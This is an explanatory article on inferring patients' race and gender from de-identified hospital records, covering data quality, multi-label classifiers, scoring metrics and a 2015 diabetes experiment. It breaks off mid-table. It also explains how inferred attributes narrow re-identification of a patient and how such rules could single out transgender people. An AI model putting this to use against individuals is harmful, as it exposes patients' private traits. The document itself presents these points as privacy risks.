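# Inferring patients' race and gender from clinical records: methods, accuracy, and what it means for privacy and fairness audits

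## What hospital records contain and why race and gender are inferred from them

Inferring a patient's race or gender from a clinical record means estimating it from the rest of the file, including diagnoses, blood tests, medicines, admission details and doctors' notes. Hospitals and researchers often delete the race and gender fields before they share records or train software on them. Other entries that correlate with race and gender remain, so a program trained on enough complete records can often recover the deleted information. This matters for privacy because patients may not expect a stranger to work out their race from their test results. It also matters for fairness audits, which compare a medical program's errors across groups of patients and so require knowing which group each patient belongs to.

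Much of the research draws on two American databases of hospital records without names. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), the current version of the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, covers 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit of one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2022. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) covers 200,859 intensive-care stays at 208 hospitals across the United States in 2014 and 2015.

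### One admission, field by field

In an invented example, a 58-year-old woman comes to a Boston emergency room in 2016 short of breath and stays five days. Her file is laid out roughly like those in the MIMIC database.

| Part of the record | Entry | Clue that remains without the race and gender fields |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic fields | Gender F; race Black; age 58 | Age only |
| Admission data | Came through the emergency room; Medicaid insurance; widowed; speaks Haitian Creole | Language points strongly to race; widowhood is commoner among women |
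| Diagnosis codes | I11.0 and I50.9 (heart failure with high blood pressure); E11.9 (type 2 diabetes); Z90.710 (no uterus or cervix) | The last code all but settles sex |
| Laboratory results | Creatinine 1.1 mg/dL; haemoglobin 11.8 g/dL | Both run lower in women on average |
| Vital signs and measurements | Blood pressure 168/94; height 161 cm | Height points to sex |
| Medicines | Furosemide; metformin; hydralazine with isosorbide dinitrate | The last pair points to race |
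| Notes | "___ is a 58 yo woman. She lives with her daughter." | "Woman", "she" |

The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases. Trained staff read the signed notes and assign the codes for billing, up to 39 for one stay, according to *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023). The three underscores in the note mark where software removed a name. US health privacy rules list 18 kinds of identifier, including names and exact locations, that a hospital must remove before it can treat records as de-identified. The list does not include race, gender or pronouns.

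Some clues to a patient's race exist because doctors and laboratories took race into account. In 2005 the US drug regulator approved the combination of hydralazine and isosorbide dinitrate for heart failure in Black patients. Until 2021 the usual formula for estimating kidney function contained a correction for Black patients (Kidane Gebremeskel, Meeks and colleagues, 2026, *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research*). If an older record contains both the creatinine value and a single final estimate of kidney function, anyone who knows the formula and the patient's age can often work out whether the laboratory applied the correction.

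Database maintainers can also add clues while improving the data. Earlier versions of MIMIC showed only a question mark for patients whose first language was not English, but since July 2024 the field has named the language.

Conclusive clues are rarer than the invented record suggests. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, built 9,368 test cases from MIMIC records and paired 9,346 of them with a copy that differed in the patient's gender. The other 22 had a complaint, such as pregnancy or a prostate problem, that made a swap implausible. That count covers only the reason for the visit, so including codes like Z90.710 from patients' full histories would raise it. Still, for most patients a program has to combine many weak clues.

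### Classifiers, training data and test data

The program that does the adding is a classifier, which learns from labelled examples to assign categories to new cases. The examples here are past admissions, and the label is whatever the race or gender field contains. A simple classifier gives points to each possible entry in a record, such as a set number for a given drug or for each gram of haemoglobin. It adds up a patient's points and outputs "female" if the total passes a threshold. The points are arbitrary at first. The program then works through thousands of labelled records, called the training data, and after each wrong answer it adjusts the points slightly toward values that would have given the right one.

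A classifier with enough adjustable parameters can match its training labels by relying on coincidences, such as three of the four patients with a rare infection being men. Researchers therefore keep some patients, called the test set, out of training and score the finished classifier on them. All of a patient's admissions must go in the same set, because two stays by the same person have so much in common that training on one and scoring on the other would hardly test the classifier. *Pain Reassessment from Pulse Waveforms with Language Model Explanations* (2026), for instance, permanently assigned each MIMIC patient to one set, with a 70% chance of going to the training set, 15% to the test set and 15% to the validation set, which developers use to choose between versions of a program.

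A classifier's high accuracy can mean little when most patients belong to one group. Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information on population health*, matched the records of 5.86 million American primary-care patients to census data, which list 4.25 million of them as White. A program that ignored the records and always answered "White" would agree with the census for about 73% of these patients. Researchers call such a program a constant baseline, and a classifier's accuracy is meaningful only if it is higher than the baseline's.

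### Where the race and gender fields come from

Hospitals usually record a patient's race at registration, where the clerk should ask the patient. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) reviews research in which clerks decided for themselves, often from the patient's surname or appearance. Staff find the question awkward, and in one survey 28% of respondents were uncomfortable giving this information to a clerk or administrator.

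The available categories also limit how race is recorded. eICU's *patient* table allows only one of Asian, Caucasian, African American, Native American, Hispanic and "Other/Unknown". MIMIC holds a separate race entry for each admission, so a patient's recorded race can differ between stays. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) resolved such conflicts by using each patient's most frequent entry.

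The categories are administrative. The US government set the standard list in 1997, largely so that agencies could monitor discrimination. When it revised the list in 2024, it called the categories "sociopolitical constructs" and said they were not defined by biology or genetics. People also move between categories. Kidane Gebremeskel and colleagues cite British census data in which 23% of the "Caribbean" and "African" groups switched category between 1991 and 2001. Ouyang and colleagues found mismatched entries for 7.2% of 4.84 million Americans who appear in more than one census from 2000 to 2020. Changes to the questions account for part of that, but the mismatches are why they do not treat even the census as the correct answer. A classifier can therefore predict recorded race, the category in the administrative file, which may differ from how the patient identifies.

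"Gender" in these databases usually means recorded sex. *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools* distinguishes three easily confused concepts: sex assigned at birth, the legal sex on identity documents, and gender identity, which is a person's own sense of being a woman, a man, both or neither. The documentation of MIMIC's *patients table* defines the gender column as the patient's "genotypical sex", while the 2023 paper on the database calls the same column "administrative gender". *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* points out that the documentation does not mention any genotyping. The column more likely comes from the F or M in the registration system.

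Gender identity is mostly absent from hospital files. *When algorithms infer gender* (Gronsbell, Thurston and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1.5 million adults at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. Every patient had a legal sex on file, but only 20% had an entry for gender identity or sex at birth. Among nearly 400,000 primary-care patients in Ontario, 0.8% had a documented gender identity.

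### How often the race field is missing or wrong

Ouyang and colleagues found that the clinic's records listed no race for 19.3% of patients. Race was missing for 17.7% of White patients, but for 35.2% of Asian patients and 39.1% of Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. In the MIMIC sample used in *Pain Reassessment from Pulse Waveforms with Language Model Explanations*, about 7% of entries read unknown, unable to obtain or declined. In the paper's second set of emergency visits, MC-MED, under 1% of race entries were blank, unknown or declined, but 34% read "Other", which is little more informative than a blank.

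When both the clinic and the census had recorded a patient's race, they disagreed 8.0% of the time. Clinics had listed two thirds of the mismatched patients as White, compared with 15% in the census. Clinics' limited menus of race options explain some of the disagreement. Of the patients whom the census counted as multiracial and the clinic as a single race, 86% came from large practices that had recorded no multiracial patients, which suggests that their software or forms did not offer that option.

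Three more studies compare records with another source and report error rates by group. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* (2023) covers births in Florida. *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* (McAdam, Richard and colleagues, 2025) compares US military health data with a questionnaire. *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record* (Cowden, Drake and colleagues, 2025) compares records with answers from the families of 561 patients at a Kansas City children's hospital. The table gives the share of each group recorded as belonging to that group.

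| Group | Florida births | Military, serving and retired | Military families | Children's hospital, patients with one identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90.7% | 93% | 35% | 95.7% |
| Black | 91.8% | 90% | 55% | 97.6% |
| Hispanic | 80.8% | 80% | 13% | 94.0% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 57.3% | 84% | 28% | too few to measure |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 28.2% | 62% | not reported | too few to measure |

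The figures for military families are so low because the form that enrols a soldier's dependants has no race question, and the database had no race recorded for about 63% of them. At the children's hospital, the problem was with patients who had more than one identity. When a family described a child as White and something else, the record reflected that only 33% of the time, whereas record and family agreed for 76.8% of children overall.

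These rates limit how accurate any classifier trained on the race field can be. If hospital records correctly identify 28% of American Indian mothers, a program that reproduced the records perfectly would misclassify the other 72% but would still score 100% when tested against those records.

### Why anyone infers race and gender

Before a hospital shares patient data, it can train a classifier on its complete records, run it on the version it plans to publish, and count how often the classifier correctly infers race and gender. Parachur Cotha and Sokolova (2015), in *Multi-Labeled Classification of Demographic Attributes of Patients*, proposed using classifiers in this kind of way for records of people with diabetes. They were concerned about quasi-identifiers, which are facts such as race, gender and age that can identify a person in combination but not alone.

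Researchers and auditors, by contrast, need to fill gaps in the race field. Outside hospitals, the usual tool is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a person's surname and neighbourhood. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in 2013 to detect racial disparities in car loans. De-identified hospital records contain neither surname nor address, so researchers working with them turn to the clinical content. *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem*, a researcher's account on Springer Nature Communities of extracting race from notes, argues for doing so despite misgivings, because disparities stay "unmeasured, and therefore ungoverned" if nobody estimates the missing entries.

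Gronsbell and colleagues found 20 studies with algorithms that infer gender from health records, mainly to find transgender patients for research. All but one used hand-written rules based on data such as diagnosis codes, prescriptions and keywords. Eleven checked only whether the patients they flagged were correctly identified, not whether they had missed any. One study that did check for missed patients, using self-reports from 1.5 million US veterans, found that diagnosis codes alone had identified 34% of the transgender patients.

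The third purpose is to check whether a model built for another task has picked up information about patients' race. Suppose developers build a program to predict which patients will die in hospital, and withhold race from it. Researchers can extract the internal values the program computes for each patient and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict race from them. If the probe succeeds, the values contain information about race, but the probe cannot show whether the program's predictions depend on that information.

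All of these methods can be misused. BISG began as a tool for studying racial disparities in healthcare, but Dong and Wang (2026) note in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* that advertisers can use it to target individuals. Gronsbell and colleagues list misuse as one of four persistent problems with inferring gender from health records. For example, the rules that find transgender patients for a study of their care could just as easily be used to produce a list of them for an employer or a hostile government, including people who had told only their doctor.

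### Attribute inference, imputation and re-identification

Suppose someone obtains the invented woman's record with race and gender deleted, runs a classifier on it and concludes that the patient is a Black woman, without learning who she is. This is attribute inference, which means working out a fact about a person from other data about that person.

Now suppose a research team has records of 50,000 admissions, a fifth of them without a race entry, and wants to compare readmission rates between groups. It estimates the missing entries and reports only the group totals. This is imputation, though the calculation may be identical to the snoop's. Dong and Wang distinguish the two by how people use the result. They count a prediction as imputation when its purpose is to audit or describe and the conclusions are about groups or structures. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy.

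Re-identification means linking a record without a name back to its owner. For example, a neighbour who knows that a 58-year-old Haitian widow went into hospital with heart failure could search the released data, find the one record that fits, and read her diabetes results and surgical history. Inferring missing attributes can help the neighbour narrow the search. If 40 records match on age and diagnosis, inferring sex might leave 20 and inferring race 3, although a wrong inference could exclude her record. Knowing her admission date would narrow the search much faster, which is why MIMIC's maintainers shift all of a patient's dates by the same random offset, hiding the real dates while preserving the intervals between events.

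## How multi-label predictions are made and scored

Parachur Cotha and Sokolova tried to predict the recorded race and gender of patients with diabetes. Race had five categories (Caucasian, African American, Hispanic, Asian and Other) and gender had two. They turned these categories into seven yes-or-no labels, so a program answers "Caucasian?", "African American?" and so on, ending with "Male?" and "Female?". With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the correct answers for an African American woman are 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.

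This is multi-label classification, in which each case can have several labels at once. It suits material like news articles, since an article can be about both politics and sport, or about neither. In these records, however, every patient has exactly one race and one gender, so the task amounts to two single-choice questions written as seven yes-or-no questions. Only ten of the 128 possible combinations of answers are valid.

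Multidimensional classification covers problems with several questions, each with its own list of answers. *Multidimensional classification of posts for online course discussion forum curation* (2025) uses it to sort students' messages. In *Meka*, Read, Reutemann and colleagues (2016) describe multi-label learning as the special case in which every question has a yes-or-no answer. Their software, Meka, handles both formats, and the 2015 experiment used it in its yes-or-no form. In that form, a program that treats the seven labels as unrelated can label a patient both male and female, or assign no race at all.

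### Four ways to predict the labels

Each method below breaks the task into ordinary classification problems and solves them with an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier. This might be a decision tree, a set of if-then rules or the points system described earlier.

Binary relevance trains a separate classifier for each of the seven labels. Each classifier estimates the probability of its label from the patient's record and assigns the label if that probability is above one half. If the estimates for a patient's race are 45% Caucasian, 40% African American, 7% Other, 5% Hispanic and 3% Asian, the program assigns no race, even though Caucasian is the most likely. Binary relevance also cannot use links between labels, because no classifier uses another's output, so a patient can receive both genders or neither. In one binary-relevance model from the 2015 results, "male" was correct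 for 70.3% of patients and "female" for 72.8%. These figures would be equal if every patient had received exactly one gender, so at least 2.5% of patients must have received both or neither.

A classifier chain runs the seven classifiers in order, giving each one the record and the answers of all the classifiers before it. The idea comes from *Classifier chains for multi-label classification* (Read, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2009). If "male" comes just before "female", the "female" classifier can learn to give the opposite of the previous answer. Likewise, the "Other" classifier can learn to answer yes whenever the classifiers for the four named races have all answered no.

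However, mistakes also pass down the chain. If the first classifier wrongly labels an African American woman Caucasian, the second will probably not label her African American, even if her record points strongly that way, because no patient in its training data had both labels. The order of the labels therefore matters. *Classifier Chains* (Read, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2019), a review of the method, gives the example of a collection of songs with six emotion labels, where swapping just the last two labels in one order caused a large drop in the score. Six labels allow 720 orders, and seven allow 5,040. One remedy is to train many chains in random orders and combine their predictions by vote, but on the songs this did no better than a middling single chain.

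Even with perfect probabilities, a chain can miss the most probable combination of labels, because it fixes each label before predicting the next. In an invented three-label example from the same review, the chain chooses a combination with a probability of 26.8%, while another has 28.8%. A program can avoid this by multiplying the probabilities along every path through the chain and choosing the path with the largest product. This takes far too long with hundreds of labels, but with seven there are only 128 paths.

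Bayesian classifier chains pass fewer predictions between classifiers. In *Bayesian Chain Classifiers for Multidimensional Classification*, Zaragoza, Sucar and colleagues first use the training data to find which labels depend on which, then build chains that follow those dependencies. In the simplest version, each label has at most one "parent", and its classifier uses only the record and the parent's prediction. The program chooses the links by measuring how much information each label gives about every other. It would link "male" and "female" first, since each determines the other. The method works less well for the race labels. If the classifiers for "Hispanic" and "Asian" both have "Caucasian" as their parent, and the prediction for "Caucasian" is no, both can still predict yes.

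The gain from this approach is small on the available evidence. *Multi-label classification with Bayesian network-based chain classifiers* (Sucar, Bielza and colleagues, 2014) compared the one-parent version with binary relevance on nine standard datasets, none of them about race or gender. The chains predicted 87.2% of individual labels correctly on average, against 86.0% for binary relevance, and every label correctly for 20.3% of cases, against 20.1%. Binary relevance was slightly ahead on label-set accuracy, which the next part defines.

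Label powerset treats each combination of labels, such as "African American woman" or "Asian man", as a single category, and one classifier chooses among them. This method uses every link between labels, and it cannot return an impossible combination because it chooses only among those that occur in the training data. However, each category has fewer training examples. If 0.7% of 1,000 training patients are Asian, the classifier has about seven examples to split between Asian men and Asian women. The number of possible combinations also doubles with each label added, though here the rules limit it to ten.

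Most of the links between labels that these methods are designed to capture exist only because each race and gender is a separate yes-or-no label. For example, a patient labeled Caucasian can't have any of the other four race labels. Using one classifier to choose among the five races and another to choose between the two genders would enforce these rules without a chain. The remaining links, between race and gender, are weak and affect only some scores.

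### Scoring one patient by hand

Suppose the patient is an African American woman and the program predicts {Caucasian, female}. Three counts are enough for most of the scores:

- *t*, the number of true labels, is 2;
- *p*, the number of predicted labels, is 2;
- *c*, the number of labels in both sets, is 1, for "female".

Two of the scores also depend on the program's confidence in each label. Suppose it gave Caucasian 0.55, African American 0.35, Other 0.05, Hispanic 0.03, Asian 0.02, female 0.70 and male 0.30.

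| Score | Formula for one patient | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Label-set accuracy | c / (t + p − c) | 1/3 |
| Exact match | 1 if the two sets are identical, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Precision | c / p | 1/2 |
| Recall | c / t | 1/2 |
| F1 | 2c / (t + p) | 1/2 |
| Hamming loss | (t + p − 2c) / 7 | 2/7 |
| One-error | 1 if the label with the highest confidence is false, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Ranking loss | wrongly ordered pairs / (t × (7 − t)) | 1/10 |

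The score for a whole test set is the average over its patients. Higher values are better for the first five scores, and lower values are better for the last three.

Label-set accuracy is the number of labels that the predicted and true sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. Here the sets share "female" and together contain Caucasian, African American and female, so the accuracy is one third. Precision is the share of predicted labels that are true, and recall is the share of true labels that the program found. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. Hamming loss counts wrong yes-or-no answers. Two of the seven answers are wrong here, because the program answered yes to "Caucasian" and no to "African American". The five right answers include a "no" for each of the three races in neither set.

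To compute ranking loss, each true label is paired with each false label, and the loss is the fraction of pairs in which the false label has the higher confidence. Two true and five false labels make ten pairs. "Female" has higher confidence than all five false labels, and "African American" has higher confidence than all of them except "Caucasian", so one pair in ten is in the wrong order and the ranking loss is 0.1.

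Parachur Cotha and Sokolova use equivalent formulas, but their text mistakenly swaps precision and recall and describes Hamming loss as the share of correct predictions.

If a program always gives one race and one gender, only three outcomes are possible for each patient.

| Questions answered correctly | Label-set accuracy | Exact match | Hamming loss | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
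| One of the two | 1/3 | 0 | 2/7 | 1/2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 4/7 | 0 |

Average F1 is then the mean of the share of patients whose race is predicted correctly and the share whose gender is predicted correctly. Hamming loss carries the same information on a different scale. Neither score distinguishes a program that predicts gender well and race badly from one with the opposite strengths, so the two separate shares are more informative.

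### What the constant baseline scores

Suppose 75% of patients are Caucasian, 55% are women, and the proportion of women is the same in every race. A constant baseline that uses the most common labels predicts {Caucasian, female} for every patient. Both labels are correct for 41% of patients (0.75 × 0.55), exactly one for 47.5%, and neither for the rest.

This baseline has an exact match of 0.41, a label-set accuracy of 0.57 and an F1 of 0.65. Its Hamming loss is 0.20, so it gets 80% of its yes-or-no answers right without using any patient records. A program that answered no for every label would get five out of seven right, or 71%. The baseline's one-error is 0.25 if it is most confident about "Caucasian". Mistakes on gender can't raise that figure, because one-error checks only one label per patient.

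All of these figures depend on the mix of patients. A label-set accuracy of 0.60 would be a small improvement on the baseline in this population, but a large one in a population where the five races were equally common and half the patients were women, because the baseline there would score only 0.27. Scores from different hospitals therefore cannot be compared directly, and even two samples from the same database can have different baselines.

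### Why the best method depends on the score

Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues (2012) showed in *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification* that using links between labels does not necessarily improve every score, contrary to what researchers had long assumed. If a program knows the exact probability of every combination of labels, it gets the best expected Hamming loss by answering yes for each label whose own probability is above one half. It can ignore links between labels, even strong ones. To get the best expected exact-match score, it needs to predict the single most probable combination.

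These two rules can give different answers for the same patient. Creatinine tends to be higher in men, and the old kidney formula assumed that it was also higher in Black patients. A high result can therefore suggest that a patient is male or Black without suggesting both. Suppose that the rest of the record also points to an African American patient, and that a program arrives at these probabilities:

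| | Man | Woman | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Caucasian | 40% | 5% | 45% |
| Total | 65% | 35% | 100% |

Individually, the most likely labels are African American (55%) and male (65%), but the patient is more likely to be a Caucasian man (40%) than an African American man (25%). Predicting {African American, male} gives a lower expected Hamming loss (0.23 against 0.26), but predicting {Caucasian, male} gives a higher chance of an exact match (40% against 25%) and a slightly higher expected label-set accuracy (0.50 against 0.48).

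The theory also explains why binary relevance sometimes predicts no race. For the patient with a 45% chance of being Caucasian, answering "Caucasian" has a 55% chance of producing two wrong labels, or 1.1 on average. Leaving race blank always produces one wrong label, because the program misses the true race. A blank therefore has a lower expected Hamming loss, though it is useless to anyone who wants to know the patient's race.

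Dembczyński and colleagues showed that the rules for Hamming loss and exact match give the same prediction when the labels are independent given the record, or when one combination of labels has a probability of at least one half. The second condition will be common when a record contains strong clues, so the choice of method matters most for patients whose records are ambiguous. When the rules give different predictions, a program that is ideal for Hamming loss can fall almost 50 percentage points short of the best possible exact match. A program that is ideal for exact match can have a Hamming loss up to 0.56 higher than necessary with seven labels. These limits cover every conceivable pattern of labels, most of which cannot occur when each patient has one race and one gender.

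Sorting the labels by their individual probabilities is enough to minimize expected ranking loss. This is proven for the version of the loss that counts wrongly ordered pairs of true and false labels, but it does not hold in general when that count is divided by the number of such pairs. It still holds here because every patient has two true and five false labels, so the divisor is always ten.

Experiments on real data broadly fit the theory. One dataset in the 2012 paper covers yeast genes, each with some of 14 possible functions. With the same simple base classifier, binary relevance had a lower Hamming loss than label powerset (0.198 against 0.210), but label powerset predicted the whole set of functions correctly for more genes (24.9% against 15.9%). On short medical texts with 45 possible codes, one classifier chain did best on both scores, as expected when the two rules mostly agree.

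In the same experiments, label powerset sometimes beats binary relevance even on Hamming loss, where in theory modeling the links between labels should not be necessary. Dembczyński and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data and traced it to the base classifier. Label powerset combines many simple classifiers into one that can draw more complicated boundaries. Once they gave binary relevance a more flexible base classifier, it solved the problem too. A difference between two methods in a results table may therefore have nothing to do with how they handle the links between race and gender.

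### How small groups disappear from the scores

If 0.7% of patients are Asian, a program that never answers "Asian" is right about that label 99.3% of the time. The constant baseline in the 2015 experiment similarly scored 99.3% or 99.4% on the label. Such a score doesn't show whether a program can recognise an Asian patient.

Averaging over patients also hides failure on a small group. A program could get every patient's gender right, and race right for everyone except Asian patients, whom it labels Caucasian. Each Asian patient would score 1/3 on label-set accuracy instead of 1, but they are so few that the average would still be 0.995.

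Macro-averaged F1 is the average of the separate F1 scores for the seven labels, so it gives small groups much more weight than averaging over patients does. In the population with 75% Caucasian patients and 55% women, the constant baseline has an F1 of 0.86 for "Caucasian", 0.71 for "female", and 0 for the other five labels, which it never predicts. Its macro-averaged F1 is 0.22, compared with 0.65 when averaging over patients. Papers often report "F1" without saying which average they used, so a reader has to check before comparing two results.

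### AUC and balanced accuracy

Two other scores give a useless program the same value whatever the group's size. Both take one group at a time and treat everyone else as non-members. Sensitivity is the share of members the program flags, and specificity is the share of non-members it does not flag. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two. The program that never answers "Asian" has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as a coin toss. When a program chooses among five races, balanced accuracy is the share of each group it classifies correctly, averaged over the five groups. A program that always gives the same answer then scores 0.2.

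AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that the program gives a higher score to a random member of the group than to a random non-member, with ties counting as half. It is calculated from the scores, so the program does not have to answer yes or no. Suppose two Asian patients receive scores of 0.30 and 0.08 for the label "Asian", and four other patients receive 0.20, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02. There are eight pairs of one Asian and one non-Asian patient. The score of 0.30 is higher than all four of the others' scores and 0.08 is higher than three, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. All six scores are below one half, so binary relevance would not predict "Asian" for any of these patients, and accuracy would not show that the program had put them nearly in the right order. A constant baseline gives everyone the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5.

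Both scores are still less certain for a small group. If 0.7% of patients are Asian, a test set of 1,000 has about seven Asian patients. If the program flags five of them, its measured sensitivity is 71%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 96%. Balanced accuracy averages this sensitivity with specificity, so half of it depends on those seven patients.

### What a flag is worth in a small group

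Neither AUC nor balanced accuracy shows how often the program is right when it says that a patient belongs to a group. That share is the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on the size of the group:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × share) / (sensitivity × share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − share))

"Share" is the group's fraction of all patients. The table applies the formula to 1,000 patients and a program with 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The program's balanced accuracy is 75% in every row.

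| Group's share of patients | Members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 350 | 100 | 78% |
| 3% | 30 | 21 | 194 | 10% |
| 0.7% | 7 | 5 | 199 | 2% |

The program distinguishes members from non-members equally well in all three cases. In the smaller groups, though, the 20% of non-members it wrongly flags greatly outnumber the members.

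A flag multiplies the odds that a patient belongs to the group by 3.5, the sensitivity divided by the share of non-members wrongly flagged (0.70 / 0.20). For a group that makes up 3% of patients, this raises the probability from 3% to about 10%, so someone who relied on a flag to infer a patient's race would be wrong about nine times in ten. A researcher who treated the 215 flagged patients as the group would mostly be studying other people, which can distort any measured disparity. For half of the flags to be right at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise from 80% to about 98%.

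## The 2015 experiment on records from 130 US hospitals

Parachur Cotha and Sokolova used a public file of hospital stays by people with diabetes to train programs to predict each patient's race and gender from the rest of the record. They knew of no earlier work that used multi-label classification to estimate the risk of identifying patients. Their best-known result is a label-set accuracy of 0.702 on 10,000 records, compared with 0.586 for a baseline that predicts the same labels for every patient. Nearly all of the improvement came from predicting gender, and most of it disappeared in a larger sample from the same file.

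### The diabetes records

The file comes from *Impact of HbA1c Measurement on Hospital Readmission Rates* (Strack, DeShazo and colleagues, 2014), which examines whether patients returned to hospital less often if staff had measured their HbA1c, a blood marker that reflects average glucose over about three months. The researchers used Health Facts, a database to which hospitals using Cerner's record software could choose to contribute. From its 74 million visits and stays, they selected hospital stays of 1 to 14 days, between 1999 and 2008, in which staff had entered a diabetes diagnosis, run laboratory tests and given medicines. That left 101,766 stays at 130 hospitals and hospital networks.

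These records contain far fewer clues than the invented Boston patient's. They have no creatinine, haemoglobin, height, language or notes, and weight is missing for 97% of stays. The only laboratory results are glucose and HbA1c, both recorded as broad ranges, and 82% of the patients in Strack and colleagues' final analysis had no HbA1c test. The only medicines listed are diabetes drugs, so the heart-failure combination approved for Black patients does not appear. Each stay has up to three diagnosis codes, cut to their first three digits. A few of these codes still reveal a patient's sex, such as 185 for prostate cancer, but they are uncommon. Complications of pregnancy and childbirth were the main diagnosis in 0.8% of stays.

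Parachur Cotha and Sokolova deleted the weight and insurance columns, which were too often blank, and the numbers identifying each stay and each patient. They kept the admitting doctor's specialty and treated "missing" as one of its values. They left predicting age for later work because it would have complicated the task. They report 98,054 remaining rows and 45 attributes, but deleting every row with a blank race or diagnosis leaves 98,053 rows. The extra one is probably the header line. They also give the size of the original file as both 101,766 and 101,767.

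They ran their first tests on the first 1,000 rows, then moved to two larger samples of 10,000 and 20,000 rows, which they describe as randomly chosen. The constant baseline predicts "Caucasian" and "female" for everyone, so its accuracy on each label equals the share of Caucasian or female patients in each of these two samples.

| Group | Cleaned file | 10,000 sample | 20,000 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
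| Caucasian | 76.6% | 79.2% | 76.1% |
| African American | 19.3% | 17.0% | 19.9% |
| Hispanic | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Other | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Women | 53.9% | 54.3% | 53.4% |

### The programs and the tests

The experiment used Meka and the scoring tools of another package, Mulan. Parachur Cotha and Sokolova first tried six multi-label methods and kept binary relevance (BR), classifier chains (CC) and Bayesian classifier chains (BCC). They combined these with several base classifiers and wrote each combination as a pair, so BCC/JRip is a Bayesian classifier chain built from JRip rule learners. They dropped one base classifier, a small neural network, because it took too long to run.

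They scored the programs with a single split into training and test records and with ten-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation divides the records into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been the test set once. The published cross-validation score is the average of the ten results, followed by a "±" figure for how much they varied. The scores below come from cross-validation unless the text mentions the single split.

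On the first 1,000 rows, the differences between programs were too small to rank them. Only five of the 18 combinations scored above the 0.526 quoted for the constant baseline. The best, at 0.540 ± 0.046, was a classifier chain built on naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each entry in the record as separate evidence. For the larger samples, Parachur Cotha and Sokolova nevertheless chose Hoeffding trees and JRip, which each had a best score of 0.533.

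### How a Hoeffding tree learns

A decision tree is a flowchart that sorts patients by one entry in the record, such as the main diagnosis, then sorts each branch by another entry, and gives an answer at the end of each branch. The program that grows the tree chooses which entry to use at each point by comparing their information gain, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the label, measured in bits. If an entry divided the patients into two equal halves, one 68% women and the other 32% women, its gain would be about 0.096 bits. If an entry identified every patient's gender, its gain would be almost 1 bit.

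An ordinary decision tree compares entries using all the training records at once. A Hoeffding tree reads the records one at a time and commits to an entry as soon as it has read enough of them. The Hoeffding bound, a result from statistics, determines how many are enough:

ε = √( R² × ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Here *n* is the number of records read so far at that point in the tree, δ is the accepted risk of choosing the wrong entry, and R is the largest possible gain, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no label. If the best entry's gain exceeds the second best's by more than ε, the tree splits on the best entry.

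Meka is built on a library called Weka, whose default risk is one in ten million. With the 900 training records of the smallest experiment, ε is about 0.095, so the best entry's gain would have to exceed the next best's by about the total gain of the 68%-to-32% split. Few entries in a diabetes record are that informative, so many of the trees may never have split. A tree that never splits gives everyone the most common label or uses naive Bayes. With 9,000 training records, ε is about 0.030. Weka also forces a split once ε drops below 0.05, which takes about 3,200 records, so the trees in the larger experiments could grow. The paper reports no changes to these defaults.

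### How JRip learns

JRip is Weka's version of RIPPER, a program that William Cohen published in 1995. It produces a list of if-then rules for the rarer answer and gives the more common answer to every patient the rules do not cover. For the label "male", a simple list might give the answer yes if the main diagnosis code is 185 (prostate cancer) or 600 (enlarged prostate), and no otherwise.

JRip learns each rule in two steps, using two separate parts of the training data:

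1. On the larger part, it starts with an empty rule and adds conditions one by one until the rule covers no patients with the wrong label.
2. On the smaller part, it tries deleting conditions from the end of the rule and keeps the shortened version if it does better. This removes conditions that fitted the first part only by coincidence.

It then sets aside the patients that the rule covers and starts on the next rule. JRip stops adding rules when a new one is wrong at least half the time on the smaller part, or when the list has become too long for the errors it prevents. Finally, it tries to replace or improve individual rules.

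Each rule must be right more than half the time, which explains much of the result for race. About a fifth of patients are African American, so a rule for that label must select patients whose odds of being African American are at least four times the average. A weaker clue never produces a "yes", even if it is real. For Asian patients, the odds would have to be more than 100 times the average. When JRip finds no acceptable rule, it predicts "no" for everyone, as the constant baseline does.

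### Gender improved and race did not

The table gives the results for BCC/JRip, which Parachur Cotha and Sokolova favoured, and for the Hoeffding tree version on the larger sample.

| Score | Baseline, 10,000 | BCC/JRip, 10,000 | Baseline, 20,000 | BCC/JRip, 20,000 | BCC/Hoeffding tree, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-set accuracy | 0.586 | 0.702 | 0.562 | 0.569 | 0.582 |
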